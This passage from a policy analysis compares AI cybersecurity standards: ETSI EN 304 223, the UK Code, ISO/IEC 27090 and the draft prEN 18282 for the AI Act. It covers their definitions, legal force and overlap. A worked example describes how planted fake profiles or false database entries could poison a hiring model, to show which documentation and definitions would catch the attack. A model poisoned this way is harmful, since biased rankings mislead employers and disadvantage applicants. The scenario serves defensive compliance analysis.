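In Britain, DSIT turned to promoting the standard among companies. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) welcomed the chance to help with this. Seventeen months earlier, most of the members who contributed to techUK's consultation response had seen no need for a national code. But techUK had also asked for closer alignment with other countries, which a European Standard provides better than a British code does, so its support was not a complete reversal. The article added that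 TS 104 216, ETSI's method for checking whether companies meet the standard, was still in development.

DSIT had promised to update the UK Code to mirror ETSI's text, and techUK expected the update soon. But in May 2026, the page for the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) still showed no update since January 2025. The provisions are almost identical, so the delay makes little difference to what companies have to do. However, a British company that reads only the Code will not find ETSI's explanation of how the company's role relates to the AI Act.

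## 2025 and 2026: ISO/IEC and AI Act standards on the same subject

While ETSI was turning the UK Code into a European Standard, SC 27 and JTC 21 were writing their own documents on AI security. JTC 21 sent out prEN 18282, a draft standard for the AI Act, for comment in May 2026. ISO and IEC published SC 27's guidance, ISO/IEC 27090, in October 2026. SC 42 contributed mainly through its terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989.

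### Two meanings of "AI system"

In EN 304 223, ETSI defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" to meet objectives set by people. This wording and ETSI's definition of inference both come from SC 42's ISO/IEC 22989, although ETSI doesn't credit the standard for either. ETSI does cite ISO/IEC 22989 for its stages of the AI life cycle. ETSI's secure design and secure development phases both fall within SC 42's design and development stage, while deployment, maintenance and end of life each match one stage. A company that plans its work by the ISO stages can therefore fit ETSI's provisions into its plan.

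For its analysis of the AI Act, published in May 2025, ETSI instead used the Act's definition, which describes a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A payroll program that applies fixed tax tables is an engineered system with human-defined objectives, so it fits the definition in EN 304 223. It probably falls outside the Act, because it infers nothing. ETSI had good reason to use the Act's own definition, but a company that reads only EN 304 223 could misjudge whether the law applies to its product.

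ETSI's draft survey *Global Ecosystem* (2024) gives nine definitions of AI, including four from cloud companies and one from ETSI's 2020 problem statement. ETSI's AI security group has thus worked with at least three definitions in six years.

JTC 21 also uses the Act's definition in prEN 18282, with almost no change except "can" in place of "may". In its 2023 review, ENISA had expected JTC 21 to base its work on ISO/IEC terms. ETSI's definition of this central term is closer to ISO/IEC's than JTC 21's is, even though only JTC 21 belongs to organisations with formal agreements for adopting ISO and IEC texts.

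In an article on EN 304 223, ETSI lists experts in SC 27 and SC 42 among those who helped keep the standard compatible with international work. This leaves open whether ETSI has a formal liaison with either subcommittee, under which they could exchange drafts, or only shares some experts with them.

### SC 27's guidance on attacks

SC 27, rather than SC 42, wrote ISO/IEC 27090. Work began in 2022, and the standard came out on 14 October 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's catalogue entry, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (ISS, 2026).

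SC 27 organised the guidance by attack. It covers at least a dozen attacks, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a consultancy's guide to the standard. The standard has about a page on each, describing the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. One annex maps the attacks to stages of the AI life cycle and to the assets they affect. The consultancy noted that SC 27 had concentrated on deliberate attacks and largely ignored accidents, bugs and malicious insiders. ETSI had made a similar distinction in its problem statement.

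ISO/IEC 27090 mostly complements EN 304 223. ETSI assigns duties to named roles but rarely explains the attacks those duties address. Like NIST's taxonomy, ISO/IEC 27090 can explain terms that ETSI leaves undefined, such as membership inference. ETSI did not list the draft of ISO/IEC 27090 as a reference, though. According to DIN's *Guidance for addressing security threats to artificial intelligence systems* (2025), that draft was open for public comment in Germany until July 2025. ETSI sent its own draft to the national bodies two months later.

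SC 27 took about four years over ISO/IEC 27090. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 only 19 months after DSIT published its first draft of the UK Code. This comparison overstates ETSI's speed, because DSIT had already done most of the drafting. The consultancy ISO27001security complained in *AI security standard 27090* that SC 27 had started in the year ChatGPT appeared and still had not finished, though it accepted that the delay came from the effort needed to reach general agreement.

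Readers also pay more for the ISO/IEC text. DIN's *Addressing security threats and compromises to artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the final draft from €233.60, while EN 304 223 is free.

JTC 21 has to take ISO/IEC 27090 into account because it is an international standard, but it doesn't have to consider ETSI's EN 304 223. Countries are free to ignore ISO/IEC 27090, but their national standards bodies had to publish EN 304 223. SC 27 wrote ISO/IEC 27090 as guidance, while EN 304 223 sets requirements. A hospital can demand in a tender that suppliers meet every "shall" in EN 304 223 and then check whether they do. It would have much less to check if it asked them to "comply with ISO/IEC 27090".

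### JTC 21's draft for the AI Act

The Commission sent its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC. ETSI said in its analysis that it had opened no work items in response. It relied on exchanging experts with JTC 21 under Mode 4, and argued that JTC 21 could cite ETSI's documents, which are public.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that ETSI's general cybersecurity committee is developing seventeen harmonised standards under a related law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components, such as browsers and routers. ETSI's smaller part in the AI Act therefore results from the Commission's choice of recipients for its standardisation request, not from a general limit on what ETSI can do.

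ETSI's analysis also links each of the 13 principles in its standard to articles of the AI Act. Seven principles correspond at least partly to Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. ETSI cautioned that conforming to one of its specifications does not always give complete assurance of meeting the corresponding article. The links are also coarse. For example, ETSI linked Principle 8, on documentation, to Articles 9, 10, 14 and 15 without working out which provision of the principle helps with which paragraph of those articles.

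The JTC 21 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is much more closely tied to the law. It supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which covers cybersecurity, and is intended mainly for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. It covers only attacks specific to AI and leaves ordinary IT security to other standards. It groups the measures against each main type of attack under the Act's own verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Other clauses cover testing and acceptance criteria.

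JTC 21 aims to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a defence is adequate. These could help supply the baseline for machine learning models that Adam Leon Smith, a co-author of *AI Agents Under EU Law*, had found missing during the British consultation. The draft allows a company to use other measures when a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided the company justifies them in its documentation. How demanding the standard is will depend partly on which justifications regulators accept.

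JTC 21 submitted the draft to public enquiry late, on 7 May 2026. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the due date as August 2025. In Germany the enquiry ran until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The iTeh entry forecasts publication on 12 January 2027, but the standard would not give a presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it.

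The delays affected all the AI Act standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of support such as harmonised standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). A month earlier, CEN and CENELEC had decided that some drafts could skip the final vote if the enquiry vote was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. Nannini and colleagues count six such drafts. If prEN 18282 is one of them, a complaint that it duplicates or contradicts EN 304 223 could not change the first edition.

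The JTC 21 draft has no normative references, so any mention of EN 304 223 in its annex on related standards or its bibliography would be informative only. The draft draws more clearly on SC 27's work. JTC 21 took its definitions of data poisoning and model theft, with small edits, from the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090, before SC 27 had published the standard. ETSI took its definition of data poisoning from the UK Code.

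### Data poisoning under four texts

Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants to employers in Germany and the UK. The AI Act treats such software as high-risk. The company trained its model partly on career profiles from public websites. In January, a training business plants thousands of fake profiles on one of these sites, describing people who won quick promotions after taking its courses. The model could learn to favour applicants who list those courses. In June, a journalist exposes the fakes.

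Provision 5.2.4-2 of EN 304 223 requires the company to document how it obtained its public training data, where the data came from and how the model uses it. ETSI's reason, given in the provision, is that developers usually discover poisoning after training, if at all. Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends recording at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection.

In this case the recommendation matters more than the requirement. The company meets the requirement by recording which site it used and how, but it cannot tell from that record whether the fake profiles are in its data. If it also recorded that it copied the site in December, it can rule them out. EN 304 223 also requires the company to check and sanitise its data, and recommends analysing logs for unexpected behaviour, but it does not specify a test for poisoning that the finished model must pass.

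| Text | What it involves for poisoned training data | What following it proves to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Appropriate measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks | This is the legal duty itself, for systems sold in the EU |
| EN 304 223 | Documenting public training data (*shall*); recording its source and the time of collection (*should*) | Evidence of good practice in both markets, but no presumption of conformity with the AI Act |
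| ISO/IEC 27090 | Advice on consequences, detection and mitigation | At most, that the company considered known attacks |
| prEN 18282 | Measures under the Act's five verbs, and tests of resistance to poisoning | Nothing special while it is a draft; a presumption of conformity in the EU if the Commission cites the final standard |

A dated record of sources would help the company respond to the attack and repair the model, but it would not keep the fake profiles out. A German regulator could therefore accept that the company had met ETSI's documentation provisions and still find that it had breached Article 15. Estonia's catalogue entry for ETSI's European Standard reflects this limit by linking the standard to no EU directive or regulation.

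In Britain, by contrast, the UK Code is voluntary and the AI Act does not apply to sales. JTC 21's standard may still become a British standard. BSI belongs to CEN, and BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) shows that BSI issued the draft for Britain on the day the enquiry opened. If CEN and CENELEC adopt the text, BSI will have to publish it unchanged, but a British company will gain a presumption of conformity only for what it sells in the EU.

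The company could follow all four texts at once and use the same records for each, but it would have more trouble with the definitions. Suppose the software also looks up employers in an online database each time it ranks an applicant, and an attacker adds false entries to the database after the model is trained. JTC 21's draft counts this as data poisoning because its definition includes data used for inference or retrieval, while ETSI's covers only training data. A company that built its list of risks from ETSI's glossary could miss the attack or file it under another name.

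### Is the work fragmented?

ENISA warned in its 2023 review that separate committees would write separate standards for the same property. The two definitions of data poisoning are a small example. ETSI made its remark about insularity in a survey meant to overcome that problem, but the survey's entry on ISO described SC 42 and omitted SC 27, which had been working on ISO/IEC 27090 for about two years by then.

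Nannini and colleagues described a similar problem for companies that build AI agents. They mapped the AI Act alongside eight other EU legal instruments and noted that ENISA's advice on autonomous agents was close, but not identical, to the requirements of prEN 18282. They added that OWASP's list of threats to agents appeared too late for the drafters of prEN 18282 to use.

Secrecy made the overlap harder to deal with. Nannini and colleagues worked from JTC 21's drafts of January 2026, but confidentiality rules prevented them from citing individual clauses of drafts that had not reached public enquiry, including prEN 18282. So before May 2026, even specialists who had the text could not publish a detailed comparison with EN 304 223. The European Ombudsman also questioned the transparency of JTC 21's work. The Commission had said that JTC 21 shared its minutes and list of participants internally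 but could not release the minutes to the public because of data protection and copyright. This makes it hard for outsiders to check how much ETSI's experts contribute under Mode 4.

There is a reasonable case for working in parallel, though. A company that wanted a European Standard on AI security at the end of 2025 could use ETSI's, while JTC 21's prEN 18282 had not yet reached enquiry. The two also have different purposes. ETSI's standard covers AI systems in general and includes staff training, vulnerability disclosure and the disposal of old models, whereas JTC 21's is designed for showing compliance with one paragraph of the AI Act.

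JTC 21 also had little capacity to take on ETSI's work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the technical board above JTC 21 postponed all new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request until the public enquiries were over. If the UK had offered its Code to JTC 21 then, the Code would have had to wait.

The rules on European Standards prevent some duplication as well. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any national standard that conflicted with EN 304 223, so France and Germany, for example, cannot keep their own conflicting baselines. This rule applies only to national standards, so it doesn't affect ISO/IEC 27090 or the UK Code, which is a government publication. It also doesn't settle conflicts between two European Standards. If CEN and CENELEC adopt prEN 18282, most European countries will publish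 it alongside EN 304 223, with two different definitions of data poisoning unless JTC 21 changes its own.

Companies could manage this overlap with a clause-by-clause comparison of the two standards. ETSI's analysis of the AI Act can't be used for this, because it came out a year before the public draft of prEN 18282. ETSI has also mapped its standard to NIST's AI profile and a text from Singapore, but that mapping is more useful to exporters than to a company preparing for Article 15. According to Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on standards and quality, JTC 21 is planning an overview of the standards that support the AI Act. The Commission did not request EN 304 223, so JTC 21 would have to decide to include it in the overview.
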